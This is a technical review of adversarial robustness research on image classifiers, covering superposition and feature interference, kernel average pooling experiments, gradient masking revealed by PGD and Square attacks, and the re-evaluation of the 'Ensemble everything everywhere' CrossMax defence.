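For poor detectors, with $c=0.5$, averaging helps if the similarity is above 0.37. For good ones, with $c=0.9$, the similarity has to be above 0.81. The simple edge kernel from the beginning has a similarity of $\cos\theta$ to a copy of itself turned by an angle $\theta$, so the similarity falls to 0.81 at 36 degrees. Averaging therefore helps a group that covers a narrow range of angles but hurts a group around a pinwheel.

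This calculation takes the kernels as given, but training can adjust them so that their averages are useful. The blend may also be what the next layer needs. A response to edges at 30 degrees is not a weakness if that layer only has to detect an edge at roughly 20 degrees.

### Superposition and interference

A network can also represent several features in one unit because it has too few units for all of them. Superposition is the representation of more features than a layer has units. Each feature $i$ has a direction $v_i$ in the space of the layer's activations, and the activations are the sum $h=\sum_i a_i v_i$, where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. If the directions have length 1, reading out feature $j$ gives

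$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

The second term is interference from other features. It would be zero if all the feature directions were at right angles to each other, but a layer with $m$ units can have at most $m$ such directions. On ordinary inputs most features are absent, so interference is usually small. An attacker can activate many features slightly so that their interference adds up.

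Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give a case with three features in two units:

$$v_1=(1,\,0),\qquad v_2=(0,\,1),\qquad v_3=(0.71,\,0.71)$$

An input that contains only feature 1, at strength 1, produces the activations (1, 0). The readouts for the three features are 1, 0 and 0.71, so feature 3 appears to be present although it is not. Suppose the network outputs the feature with the largest readout, and an attacker wants it to output feature 3. The most efficient perturbation changes each feature $i$ in proportion to $v_i\cdot(v_3-v_1)$, which equals −0.29, 0.71 and 0.29 for features 1, 2 and 3.

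A perturbation of length 0.36 changes the feature strengths from (1, 0, 0) to (0.87, 0.31, 0.13). This ties readouts 1 and 3 at 0.96, although feature 1 is still by far the strongest in the input. Most of the change is in feature 2, which is neither the original answer nor the new one. With three units and no interference, the attacker would need a perturbation of length 0.71 to tie the two readouts, and features 1 and 3 would then be equally strong. Any further change would make 3 the correct answer.

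The arrangement of the directions matters as well as their number. An attacker who wants to change the answer from 1 to 2 gains nothing by changing feature 3, because $v_3\cdot(v_2-v_1)=0$. If $v_3$ were (0.71, −0.71) instead, the layer would still have three features in two units, but this product would be −1.41 and feature 3 would be the one to change most.

### Experiments that vary superposition

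Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. They trained 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them, varying how often the features occurred. Such a network represents more features when each one is rarely present, so this varied the amount of superposition. They then attacked each network with L2 perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Networks with more features per unit were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where features shared units in opposite pairs. When one feature of such a pair is present, the other's readout is negative, and ReLU sets it to zero.

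They also tested whether changing robustness changes superposition. Adversarial training made the small networks represent fewer features per unit, and in the pair they compared in detail, average interference was about half as large as without it. In these networks, then, superposition and robustness affect each other.

Gorton and Lewis could test only the second direction in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, because they had no way to control superposition in a real network. They used sparse autoencoders to compare networks adversarially trained with different perturbation budgets. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that reconstructs a layer's activations from a few directions in a large dictionary. The activations of more robust networks were easier to reconstruct, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less superposition. But activations confined to fewer dimensions would also be easier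 to reconstruct, even if their features interfered with each other as much as before.

Stevinson and colleagues used an artificial task in which they could compute the correct answer after any perturbation. Each input contains evidence for $k$ classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. The network must pass this input through $m$ units. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct one. With as many units as classes, the network represented the classes as directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

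With fewer units than classes, accuracy under attack fell steeply:

| Size of the layer | One class per unit | Two per unit | Three per unit | Four per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two units | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five units | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The perturbations that PGD found were almost parallel to those the interference formula predicts, with cosines from 0.92 to 0.97. The formula also predicts when attacks will transfer. For classes whose evidence was unrelated, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. When all the classes were correlated in a fixed pattern, the networks arranged their features almost identically and 98% of attacks transferred. Photographs contain many such correlations, so separately trained image classifiers could share weaknesses.

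Giving the last hidden layer as many units as there are classes made real image classifiers only slightly more robust. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, another common type of image network, on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the class scores. When they increased this layer from two units to ten, clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, but accuracy under L-infinity perturbations of up to 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. The remaining vulnerability may come mainly from interference in earlier layers or from something else. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

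### Which features robust training drops

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used Gorton and Lewis's small networks to find out why adversarial training reduces superposition. Of the 100 features, 30 had values of up to 6 and the other 70 had values of at most 0.2. At all four levels of sparsity tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. At two of those levels, the normally trained network dropped none.

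The design almost guarantees this outcome. The attacker's budget was a tenth of the average input length, or about 0.9 or more, which is several times the largest value a weak feature could have. An attacker could therefore erase or fake any weak feature, so representing it was of little use. Still, the experiment suggests a plausible mechanism in which robust training discards the features that are easiest to overwrite, and having fewer features reduces interference.

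Robust training does not always reduce the number of features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured superposition with a sparse autoencoder by computing each dictionary entry's share $p_i$ of the total activation and then an effective number of features:

$$F=e^{-\sum_i p_i\log p_i}$$

Four entries with equal shares give $F=4$. If one entry has 97% of the activation and three have 1% each, $F$ is 1.2. Dividing $F$ by the number of units gives the amount of superposition.

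Adversarial training lowered $F$ when the task was hard for the size of the network and raised it when the network had spare capacity. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it reduced $F$ by up to half in early layers but increased it up to fourfold in late ones. This increase was smaller in narrower networks and disappeared at a quarter of the normal width. ImageNet is a much harder task than CIFAR-10, so Gorton and Lewis may have seen only the case where the network has too little capacity. A defence that reduces superposition may therefore help small networks, while a large network may become robust by adding features.

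### What grouping should cost

None of these papers studies a grouped network, so applying their findings to KAP is an inference. If several units represent each feature, a layer of a given size can represent fewer features. If training then drops the least useful ones, the directions of the remaining features can be closer to perpendicular, with less interference between them. The lower capacity could explain why KAP networks lose some clean accuracy, although training with noise could also cause that loss.

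The closest evidence is from dropout, which also rewards a network for spreading a feature over several units. Bereska and colleagues found that dropout reduced the effective number of features in small networks by up to half, with the sharpest reductions in narrow networks. They suggest that redundant copies of features use up capacity. But they did not test these networks against adversarial attacks, and dropout by itself gives little protection against adversarial perturbations.

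The inference could also fail because grouping reduces the number of independent directions along with the number of features. Suppose a layer of 64 units represents 96 features, or 1.5 per unit, and grouping leaves 32 independent directions. Interference falls only if the network then represents fewer than about 48 features. If it keeps all 96, there are three per direction and interference gets worse. Stevinson and colleagues observed something similar in a vision transformer, where strong weight decay reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6 and the attacks then followed the interference pattern much more closely. KAP combined with weight decay also suppresses many patterns of weights, so it could have the same effect.

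KAP could still help by changing which features interfere. Neighbouring units on the sheet detect similar features, so much of the interference may be between edges at 20 and 30 degrees rather than between an edge and an unrelated texture. An attacker would then have to change the picture in a way that resembles the feature under attack. This would fit the case of three features in two units, where the arrangement of the features determined which inputs the attacker could use.

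### A measurement that would test this

Bereska and colleagues' measure can be applied directly to a KAP network because, for convolutional layers, it treats each image position as a separate sample and counts features across channels. The comparison needs networks trained with the same noise and weight decay that differ only in the size of the averaging window, including one with no averaging. The sparse autoencoders should have identical settings, since the count depends on them, and their input activations should be scaled to the same spread.

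For each layer, one would then divide $F$ by the number of dimensions the activations occupy, for example the number of principal components that explain 95% of their variance. Dividing by the number of channels would make KAP look better than it is, because averaged channels are partly copies of each other. One would also measure the cosines between the dictionary directions to see how much features interfere and whether the interfering features are similar.

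If the capacity argument is right, larger windows should reduce both interference and the number of features per occupied dimension, and should increase robust accuracy. If the number of features $F$ falls only in proportion to the number of occupied dimensions, grouping has just made the layer narrower. An ordinary network with few enough channels to occupy the same number of dimensions should then be equally robust.

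## Experiments with kernel average pooling

Bashivan and colleagues tested KAP by adding an averaging layer after every convolution in ResNet-18 networks and training the networks with random noise. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes), Tiny ImageNet (a reduced ImageNet) and ImageNet. For comparison, they trained ResNet-18 networks without KAP, either normally, with noise, or adversarially. The network trained only with noise is the most informative baseline, because training with noise makes a network less sensitive to perturbations even without KAP.

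The noise is larger overall than the perturbations in the attacks, but it moves the image much less in any particular direction. At a noise level (standard deviation) of 0.1, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5, while the attacker's L2 budget in the later experiments is 1.0. Because the noise points in a random direction, it typically moves the image by only 0.1 along any particular one. A perturbation of length 1.0 is ten standard deviations long, far beyond what training usually covers in that direction.

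### The 2022 and 2023 results

In the first version of the paper, from September 2022, the KAP networks kept between 41.8% and 44.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.031 (about 8/255). The adversarially trained network kept 43.0%. The abstract described KAP as matching adversarial training without training on any adversarial examples.

The revised version, from May 2023, uses L2 perturbations of up to 1.0, twice the usual limit. It compares the KAP networks with standard adversarial training and with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises a network for changing its prediction between an image and a perturbed copy. Under AutoAttack, the KAP networks had 19.4% to 31.3% accuracy, compared with 36.8% for standard adversarial training and 49.6% for TRADES. The revised abstract drops the claim that KAP matches adversarial training.

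The two versions use different norms and budgets, so the drop from about 44% to 31% doesn't mean that KAP got worse. It is more surprising how its standing changed relative to adversarial training. Noise during training penalises the L2 length of a unit's weights, and averaging also reduces that length, so if anything one would expect KAP to compare better under L2 than under L-infinity.

Part of the explanation may be that the adversarially trained baseline KAP matched in 2022 was weak. Its 43.0% is slightly below the 44.04% that RobustBench lists for the adversarially trained model from 2017. The ensemble by Li, Guo and colleagues reached 51.75% at the same budget with three ResNet-20 networks, which together have less than a tenth as many weights as one ResNet-18.

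### PGD and Square disagree

The 2023 results for individual attacks are a bigger problem for KAP than its distance from the baselines. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Under PGD | Under Square |
|---|---|---|
| KAP, noise level 0.1 | 63.1% | 20.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 38.1% | 56.0% |

PGD does more damage than Square to the adversarially trained network, as expected, because PGD can use the weights and Square can't. On the KAP network, Square does more damage than PGD, which is the standard warning sign of gradient masking. For at least 43% of the test images (63.1 minus 20.1), Square found an adversarial example and PGD didn't.

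Poor tuning of PGD can also produce this pattern, but it is less likely here because PGD left the adversarially trained network with 38.1% accuracy, only 1.3 points above its AutoAttack result. PGD therefore works well on one ResNet-18 and badly on another, which suggests that the cause is in the KAP network.

Because AutoAttack includes Square, its figures are less prone to this problem than the PGD figures, but they could still be much too high. No KAP network scored below 19.4% under AutoAttack, and this network can't have scored above the 20.1% it scored under Square, assuming the same images and settings. The three gradient attacks in AutoAttack therefore lowered its accuracy by at most 0.7 points beyond what Square did alone, so its AutoAttack result is in effect a measurement by Square.

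Square is usually a weak attack. The adversarially trained network kept 56.0% accuracy under it, 19.2 points more than under AutoAttack. If Square overstated the KAP network's robustness by the same amount, that network's accuracy would fall from 19.4% to close to zero. There is no particular reason to expect the same error for both networks, so this isn't an estimate, but it shows that the 19.4% could be much too high.

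The network with 31.3% must have been trained with different settings, because the one at noise level 0.1 is at the bottom of the range. How seriously to take the 31.3% depends heavily on whether that network's gradients are more useful to an attacker.

### Averaging made Square more effective

Bashivan and colleagues state that adding KAP improves robustness against all attacks, but their results for the Square attack contradict this. The noise-only network kept 34.6% accuracy under Square, 14.5 percentage points more than the KAP network at noise level 0.1.

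Square is the only attack here that misleading gradients can't affect, and its results don't support the claim that averaging helps. They also don't prove that the noise-only network is more robust, because each figure is an upper limit on robust accuracy and a better attack could lower either one.

It's unclear why averaging would make a network more vulnerable to Square. It may be because the attack changes whole blocks of pixels at once. Neighbouring kernels on the sheet differ mostly in fine detail, such as the exact angle of an edge, so averaging removes some of that detail and keeps the coarse patterns they share. The network might then depend more on coarse patterns, which blocks of changed pixels can resemble. One could test this by attacking both networks with perturbations restricted to coarse or to fine patterns.

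### How a differentiable network can mislead PGD

With the noise off, KAP has none of the usual causes of gradient masking, and an attacker can calculate its gradient exactly. An attack that follows this gradient can still fail, because the gradient describes the loss only very close to the point where it is calculated.

Suppose the loss rises with the distance $t$ that an attacker moves in some direction, but with small ripples on the way:

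$$\mathcal{L}(t)=0.5\,t+0.1\sin(40\,t)$$

The slope is $0.5+4\cos(40t)$, so the ripples determine its sign almost everywhere. An attacker who starts at $t=0$ and climbs in very small steps gets stuck at the top of the first ripple, at $t=0.04$, where the loss is 0.12, although the loss is 0.57 at the full budget of $t=1$. Square would find the higher value easily, because it makes changes that use the full budget and compares only the losses before and after.

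Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, found strong gradient masking in networks that, like those with KAP, have no obvious cause of it. They placed a small convolutional network in front of an existing classifier, with a skip connection that carries the original image past the small network. They trained only the small network, for about one epoch (one pass through the training data) at a low learning rate. Every part of the combined network is differentiable, yet gradient attacks mostly failed against it. The Square attack partly overcame the masking, much as it did with KAP.

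The two designs have little in common apart from being differentiable, so this result doesn't explain what happens inside a KAP network, but it removes the main reason for doubting that masking could occur there. Another possible cause is extreme confidence, which one could test by dividing the class scores by a constant, as Croce and Hein did, and running PGD again. If accuracy stayed near 63%, ripples or curvature would be the more likely cause.

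### Changes in activations

Bashivan and colleagues also measured how much the activations in KAP networks change when an attacker perturbs the image. This makes sense because the theory behind KAP concerns hidden units rather than final labels. If averaging works as intended, a perturbation should shift a group's mean less than it shifts a typical unit in an ordinary network.

The result depends on how effective the perturbation is, though. If PGD gets stuck early, it returns a perturbation that hardly affects the network, and the activations change little for that reason alone. Showing that a layer is stable requires perturbations that fool the network, such as those found by Square, or ones optimised to change that layer as much as possible.

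The scale of the activations also matters, because a small change before normalisation may be a large one afterwards. The fair measure is therefore the size of the change relative to how much the same unit varies between ordinary images.

### Adding noise after the attack

In another experiment in the 2023 version, Bashivan and colleagues made adversarial examples with the noise off and then had the network classify them with the noise on. Accuracy on these examples rose from 21.7% to 67.4%.

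The network misclassified 78.3% of the attacked images. Noise reduced this error rate by a net 45.7 percentage points, which is 58% of the errors. That share would be higher if it excluded images that the network misclassifies even without an attack.

A flat decision boundary can't produce a recovery above 50%. If an adversarial example lies a distance $d$ beyond a flat boundary, noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ carries it back with probability

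$$\Phi\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

This is at most one half, for an example exactly on the boundary. A recovery of 58% therefore requires many examples to lie in small misclassified regions mostly surrounded by correctly classified points. This argument holds for noise added to the image. If noise is also added in later layers, it applies to the boundary in the space of those layers' activations. Many small misclassified regions would also be hard to find with gradients, which is consistent with the disagreement between PGD and Square.

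The experiment doesn't measure how secure the network is when it uses noise, because the attacker didn't know about the noise. Most attacks stop, or at least count as successful, once the label is wrong, so they have no reason to prefer a broad region of wrong answers to a tiny pocket. Someone who expects noise would instead maximise the average loss over many noisy copies:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{n}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(f(x+\delta+n),\,y\right)\right]$$

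In practice, the attacker follows the mean gradient over perhaps 20 random draws of the noise. The attack is then less likely to settle in the small pockets, because most noisy copies fall outside them.

Suppose the boundary is 0.5 away from an image, the attack budget is 1.0 and $\sigma$ is 0.1. By the formula for a flat boundary, noise restores the right answer almost half the time if the attacker stops just past the boundary, but less than once in a million tries if the attacker uses the rest of the budget to move five standard deviations past it.

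Averaging the gradient over noise may even help the attacker against a network with masked gradients. In the example with ripples, averaging over noise in $t$ with a standard deviation of 0.1 would shrink the ripples to less than a thousandth of their size and leave the overall slope unchanged. Noise at test time could therefore make KAP easier to attack with gradients. Nobody seems to have tried this on a KAP network.

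The purpose of the training noise also conflicts with the use of noise as a defence. A network trained on noisy images learns to give the same answer with and without noise. The better it learns this, the less noise will change its answers, including its wrong answers on adversarial examples. The large recovery suggests that the KAP network hadn't learned this very well around these examples.

### Noise during the attack

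The 2022 version includes runs with the noise on during the attack. This is a fairer test than adding noise afterwards, since the attacker is attacking the network that will classify the result. But it's a hard test only if the attack averages over the noise.

A standard gradient attack may otherwise follow the noise instead of the loss. Square has a similar problem. Suppose a change to the image raises the true loss by 0.01, but noise gives each reading of the loss a standard deviation of 0.1. Comparing two readings then detects the improvement only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. A reading that is high by luck can also become the value to beat, causing Square to reject real improvements. Averaging 400 readings on each side of the comparison would raise the detection rate to 92%, but would take 400 times as much computation.

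Randomness can disable the only attack in AutoAttack that doesn't use gradients, which leaves no effective attack against a network that already masks its gradients. Boytsov and colleagues combined their gradient-masking networks into randomized ensembles and showed that AutoAttack can then greatly overestimate robustness. On CIFAR-10, one ensemble with adversarially trained classifiers behind the front ends had 90.8% accuracy under the full AutoAttack at 8/255, but an attack designed for the ensemble reduced this to 18.2%. Similar ensembles without adversarial training had almost no accuracy left under such attacks.

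A high AutoAttack score for a KAP network with noise would therefore be weak evidence of robustness, particularly given the results for PGD and Square with the noise off. Distinguishing real robustness from a failure to find existing adversarial examples would require an attack that averages over the noise and also deals with the masking.

### Certified accuracy

Bashivan and colleagues also plot certified accuracy, which gradient masking can't inflate. However, the certified results don't apply to the noise-free network tested with AutoAttack.

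The noise level also limits the radius that can be certified. At a noise level of 0.1, the limit of about 3.8σ is a radius of 0.38, well short of the L2 budget of 1.0 in the attacks. Certifying any image at a radius of 1.0 requires a noise level of at least 0.26, and at that level all the copies must get the same label. At a noise level of 0.5, the winning class needs about 98% of the votes to certify the same radius.

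The certified results of Horváth, Müller and colleagues are a useful comparison because they cover the same dataset and L2 radius of 1.0. Their single 110-layer networks, which don't average kernels, had a certified accuracy of 22.0% with noise alone and 36.0% with the consistency term. The best KAP network's accuracy of 31.3% under AutoAttack is only an upper limit on its robust accuracy.

An ordinary network with randomized smoothing can thus guarantee higher accuracy than the best KAP network achieved against a standard set of attacks. The comparison is rough, since the architectures differ and Horváth and colleagues tested only 500 images. Still, randomized smoothing, the older method, looks better for protection from L2 perturbations if enough computing power is available.

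### Depth, group size and pooling by the maximum

Bashivan and colleagues varied the network's depth, the size of the kernel groups and the noise level, and replaced the mean with the maximum. They present the results as curves. These ablations are meant to show which parts of the design matter, but each has a complication.

The comparison with the maximum is the cleanest test of the theory. Taking the largest of nine outputs also makes a layer combine neighbouring kernels, but an attacker can raise the result by raising only one output. In the earlier example with nine kernels, the maximum can shift by 1 per unit of budget, as much as a single kernel can, while the mean can shift by only 0.58. The mean should therefore do better if KAP works by limiting the worst shift. If the two perform about equally, the benefit probably comes from something else, such as the noise.

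Larger groups also make a layer effectively narrower, so experiments that vary group size should include narrower ordinary networks for comparison. The noise level affects a network with or without KAP, so each noise level needs its own baseline without averaging.

In all of these curves, a setting that masks gradients more strongly looks better under PGD even if it leaves the network no more robust. Since PGD overstated the accuracy of at least one KAP network by 43 points or more, an ablation is informative only if it uses Square or a better attack.

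Bayat, a collaborator on the project, looks at network size in more detail in *Scaling Law for Adversarial Robustness*, an undated set of slides. Bayat trained KAP networks of different depths and widths on CIFAR-100 and tested them on clean images, on noisy images, under PGD and under AutoAttack. Accuracy on clean and noisy images rose with both depth and width. Accuracy under attack rose roughly linearly with depth, but the result depended on the attack.

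One would expect that dependence if part of the improvement under PGD came from masking. Bayat lists the effect of size on different attacks as a question for later work.

With a fixed 3 by 3 window, each output is the mean of at most nine kernels, however wide the layer is. Widening the layer adds groups but doesn't reduce the variance of any one group's mean. The slides' argument that a larger model amounts to a larger ensemble because it has more kernels is therefore not quite right here. Extra depth does add more rounds of averaging, but it also makes an ordinary network more capable. Without results from ordinary networks of the same sizes, we can't tell from the trend how much KAP contributes.

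### ImageNet

The ImageNet experiments matter because defences often work better on small images with few classes. Qian and colleagues, from the same laboratory, later tested networks with KAP-type layers on ImageNet under AutoAttack, with L2 perturbations of up to 1.0. They report that these networks were strongly resilient compared with a plain ResNet-18, and more so when each unit was averaged with a wider neighbourhood.

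They list no training noise among their changes to the network. If there was none, this result is better evidence for averaging itself than the CIFAR-10 results are, because noise can't explain the difference. The result is also more trustworthy than one from PGD alone, because AutoAttack includes Square.

However, the perturbations were very small. An L2 budget of 1.0 allows an average change of 4.6 steps out of 255 for each value in a CIFAR-10 image. An ImageNet image at the usual 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values, so the same budget allows only about 0.7 of a step for each. Plain networks fail even at this level, so beating one isn't a demanding standard. The experiment also didn't include an adversarially trained network.

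The shrinking window and the activations carried over from the previous layer could also affect robustness, so averaging over more kernels may not account for the whole gain.

### Savings in training and losses in accuracy

The strongest practical argument for KAP is that it takes little compute to train, which Bashivan and colleagues put at about 14% of the compute needed for adversarial training.

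This saving in computation comes from not attacking each training batch, so the noise-only network gets it too. Averaging is worth including only if it improves on that network, and under the Square attack it made things worse. Adversarial training can also be done with less computation. With a single-step attack, each batch needs about one extra forward and backward pass, which roughly doubles the computation of normal training instead of multiplying it by nine. A comparison at equal computation would have to include this option.

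KAP networks also lose accuracy on unaltered images, and the loss can be large on a hard dataset. The ImageNet network by Qian and colleagues lost almost a quarter of the plain ResNet-18's accuracy. Dehghani and colleagues, from the same laboratory, count that network among topographic models that typically lose 15% to 37% of their accuracy in relative terms. Adversarial training lowers accuracy too, but Bunzel measured that loss on CIFAR-10, so it's hard to say which method lowers it more.

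Users are certain to lose accuracy on clean images, but how much they gain under attack depends on how good the attacker is. The uncertainty about robust accuracy therefore matters more than it would for a defence with no side effects.

### No outside tests so far

All of these results come from one laboratory and its collaborators. Bashivan and colleagues appear to have released the paper only as a preprint, which is the only form listed in a September 2024 copy of dblp, a computer science bibliography. No one seems to have published a peer review of the paper, an independent replication or an adaptive attack on KAP.

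Bayat describes research on adversarial examples as a cycle in which one group proposes a defence and another designs an attack that breaks it. KAP has probably gone unbroken because it has received little attention, since an adaptive attack wouldn't be difficult to build. The attacker can merge the averaging into the convolutions and work with a plain ResNet-18. Square's successful perturbations would make good starting points for a gradient attack, because they are already past the region where PGD gets stuck. Averaging gradients over nearby points would smooth out small ripples in the loss. Perturbations made on the noise-only network might also transfer, since it has the same architecture and was trained on the same noisy images.

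## Other ensembles inside one network and how they fared under attack

Independent researchers have attacked several other designs that draw an ensemble from a single network, and the results give some idea of how KAP might fare. The best-documented case is *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024), which reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, at the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255 and without adversarial training. That would have placed it third on RobustBench at the time. A smaller version of the design later had 11% robust accuracy under a stronger attack.

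### Four resolutions and many heads

The network takes four copies of each image as input. For a CIFAR-10 image, the copies are 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide. Each copy gets random noise, is scaled back up to 32 pixels and gets more noise. Each copy also gets small random shifts and changes in contrast and colour. Each copy has three colour channels, so the input has 12, and only the network's first layer has to change to accept it.

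Fort and Lakshminarayanan compare this to the human eye, which jitters constantly and has high resolution only at its centre. A fine checkerboard perturbation largely disappears in the smaller copies. But a perturbation that brightens a whole block of 8 by 8 pixels survives in all four, so an attacker can still use coarse patterns.

The ensemble's members are linear classifiers, called heads, attached to the layers of this one network. Each head predicts the class from its layer's activations. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked the final output of an ordinary 152-layer ResNet and found that the heads on most earlier layers still predicted the right class. Attacks on a middle layer likewise had little effect on the early and late layers.

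An attack aimed at one head tends not to fool the others, but an attacker who knows the design can target all the heads together, as with separate models.

### The CrossMax rule

CrossMax is the rule that combines the heads' class scores. Its purpose is to stop a single badly fooled head from deciding the answer. Suppose the picture shows a ship and an attacker has fooled the last of three heads:

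| Head | Ship | Frog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Middle | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Late | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| Mean | 3 | 5.33 | 1.33 |

The mean picks frog because of one extreme score. CrossMax starts by subtracting each head's highest score from all of that head's scores, so every head's favourite class gets 0. Then, for each class, it subtracts the highest score that any head now gives that class. The final score of a class is its $k$-th highest score across the heads. With $k=2$, the example becomes:

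| Head | Ship | Frog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | −3 | −1 |
| Late | −12 | 0 | −7 |
| Second highest | 0 | −2 | −1 |

CrossMax outputs "ship", the class that two of the three heads favour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea for CrossMax from auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so one extreme bid doesn't set the price. Their released code uses $k=3$.

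Subtracting each class's highest score removes the overall level of that class, so a class can do well by getting similar scores from several heads, even if those scores are all low. This is why truck finishes ahead of frog although no head ranks truck first.

### The claimed robustness

These are the robust accuracies that Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported under the version of AutoAttack for random models:

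| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Four resolutions, ordinary output | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| With heads and CrossMax | 53.1% | 46.3% |
| Three such networks combined | 71.9% | 48.2% |
| The same, with light adversarial training | 78.1% | 51.3% |

The CIFAR-10 figures come from only 128 images, so the 71.9% has a standard error of about four percentage points. The model listed at 48.2% had an accuracy of 37.3% after the last attack in the sequence. The 48.2% seems to come from classifying the final attacked images again with fresh random noise.

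The pictures in the paper were probably more persuasive than the numbers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a uniform grey image and followed the gradient towards a class such as "apple". With an ordinary network this produces something like static, but with theirs it produced a recognisable apple. Gradients that lead to an apple are evidently useful, at least for large changes, so gradient masking seemed unlikely.

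### The re-evaluation

Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with the released code and attacked it on 100 test images, repeating each measurement ten times because of the randomness. They had the version with heads and CrossMax on a single network. The larger models behind the 72% figure were not public. Their attack improved in stages:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
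| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that uses a mean instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

A second attack used one of AutoAttack's methods with similar changes. It also allowed perturbations of up to three times the budget at first, then twice, which makes a promising direction easier to find. It spent the last 40% of its steps within the budget. This attack reduced accuracy to 13.8% on CIFAR-10 and 15.9% on CIFAR-100. The two attacks came from separate evaluations by different groups, so their close agreement is reassuring. Together, they reduce accuracy to 10.9% and 13.6%.

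An accuracy of 11% on 100 images has a standard error of about three points, which is far too small to matter next to a drop of 51 points.

Existing checks would have shown signs of a problem with the original evaluation. Zhang and colleagues ran that evaluation on the unit test in which every input is guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, and the evaluation found one only 60% of the time. They also plotted the loss around a test image and found it full of spikes. Most of the spikes disappeared when they kept the random noise fixed, but a substantial dip remained, so randomness wasn't the only obstacle to gradient attacks.

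### Why a plain mean made a better attack

The worked example shows how an attack that follows the gradient through CrossMax can go wrong. Ship's final score is exactly 0 while two heads rank ship first. Small changes to the image leave the score at 0, so it contributes no gradient.

Frog's final score is the early head's score for frog minus its score for ship. The middle head has no influence on it, although the attacker may need to move that head too. Truck is worse. Its final score comes from the middle head, minus the best score that any head gives truck, which is the early head's:

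$$(1-5)-(1-4)=-1$$

Raising the early head's score for truck therefore *lowers* truck's final score. An attacker who follows this gradient to get the answer "truck" will reduce the early head's score for truck, even though that head is the easiest to attack.

With a plain mean, each head's score for frog always has a weight of one third. The attack keeps pushing all the heads towards frog at once. Suppose it changes the early head's scores to 3 for ship and 3.5 for frog. Frog now has the highest score in two of the three heads, and CrossMax also outputs frog.

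Zhang and colleagues used the mean in place of CrossMax only to make the perturbations, then measured accuracy on the original network with CrossMax. These perturbations cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 54.0% to 32.6%. If CrossMax had removed adversarial examples, most of the perturbations made for the mean would have failed against it, so the examples already existed and the direct attack had missed them.

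Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also tried a mean, as a check for gradient masking, but they both attacked and measured the version with the mean. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 model with both subtractions, the mean gave 39.1% robust accuracy, while taking the second-highest score gave 57.8%. They reasoned that masking would have caused a larger drop. But a gap of 19 points is just what one would expect if CrossMax were keeping the attack from finding adversarial examples. Their test could not distinguish this from real robustness because they did not feed the images made for one version to the other.

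### Averaging over randomness in an attack

The usual way to attack a network with random noise is to follow the mean gradient over $m$ runs with different noise $n_i$:

$$g=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_x\,\mathcal{L}\left(f_{n_i}(x),\,y\right)$$

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient for each pixel value. Suppose the true slope at some pixel is a tenth as large as the standard deviation of the random variation, and the variation is normally distributed. The sign is then right with probability

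$$\Phi\left(0.1\sqrt{m}\right)$$

The figure is 54% for a single run, 67% for 20 runs and 84% for 100. With one run per step, an attack is close to guessing, so someone who sees it fail could easily conclude that the network is robust.

Taking many small steps can also partly average out random errors in the gradient, since these tend to cancel over time and leave the true slope. Zhang and colleagues think this is why plain PGD with 500 steps beat AutoAttack, a more sophisticated attack. Averaging over more than 100 runs per step gave them no consistent improvement. With 400 steps and 100 runs per step, the attack computes 40,000 gradients per image, which is a lot of computation but quite practical for testing a defence.

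Averaging over randomness doesn't help an attacker get past CrossMax, because its misleading gradients are the same in every run. In the attack on CIFAR-10, changing CrossMax to a mean lowered accuracy by 21 points, and averaging over randomness then lowered it by another 5. An attacker has to find each source of masking separately, and a general-purpose tool may deal with only one.

### The error in the first version of the attack

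The first version of the re-evaluation, from November 2024, incorrectly reported robust accuracy near zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the error to the attack's use of repeated rounds, each of which stayed within 8/255 of the previous round's output instead of the original image. The total change was therefore about 16/255 after two rounds and 31/255 after four, and it could reach 160/255 after all twenty, which is large enough to obscure the image.

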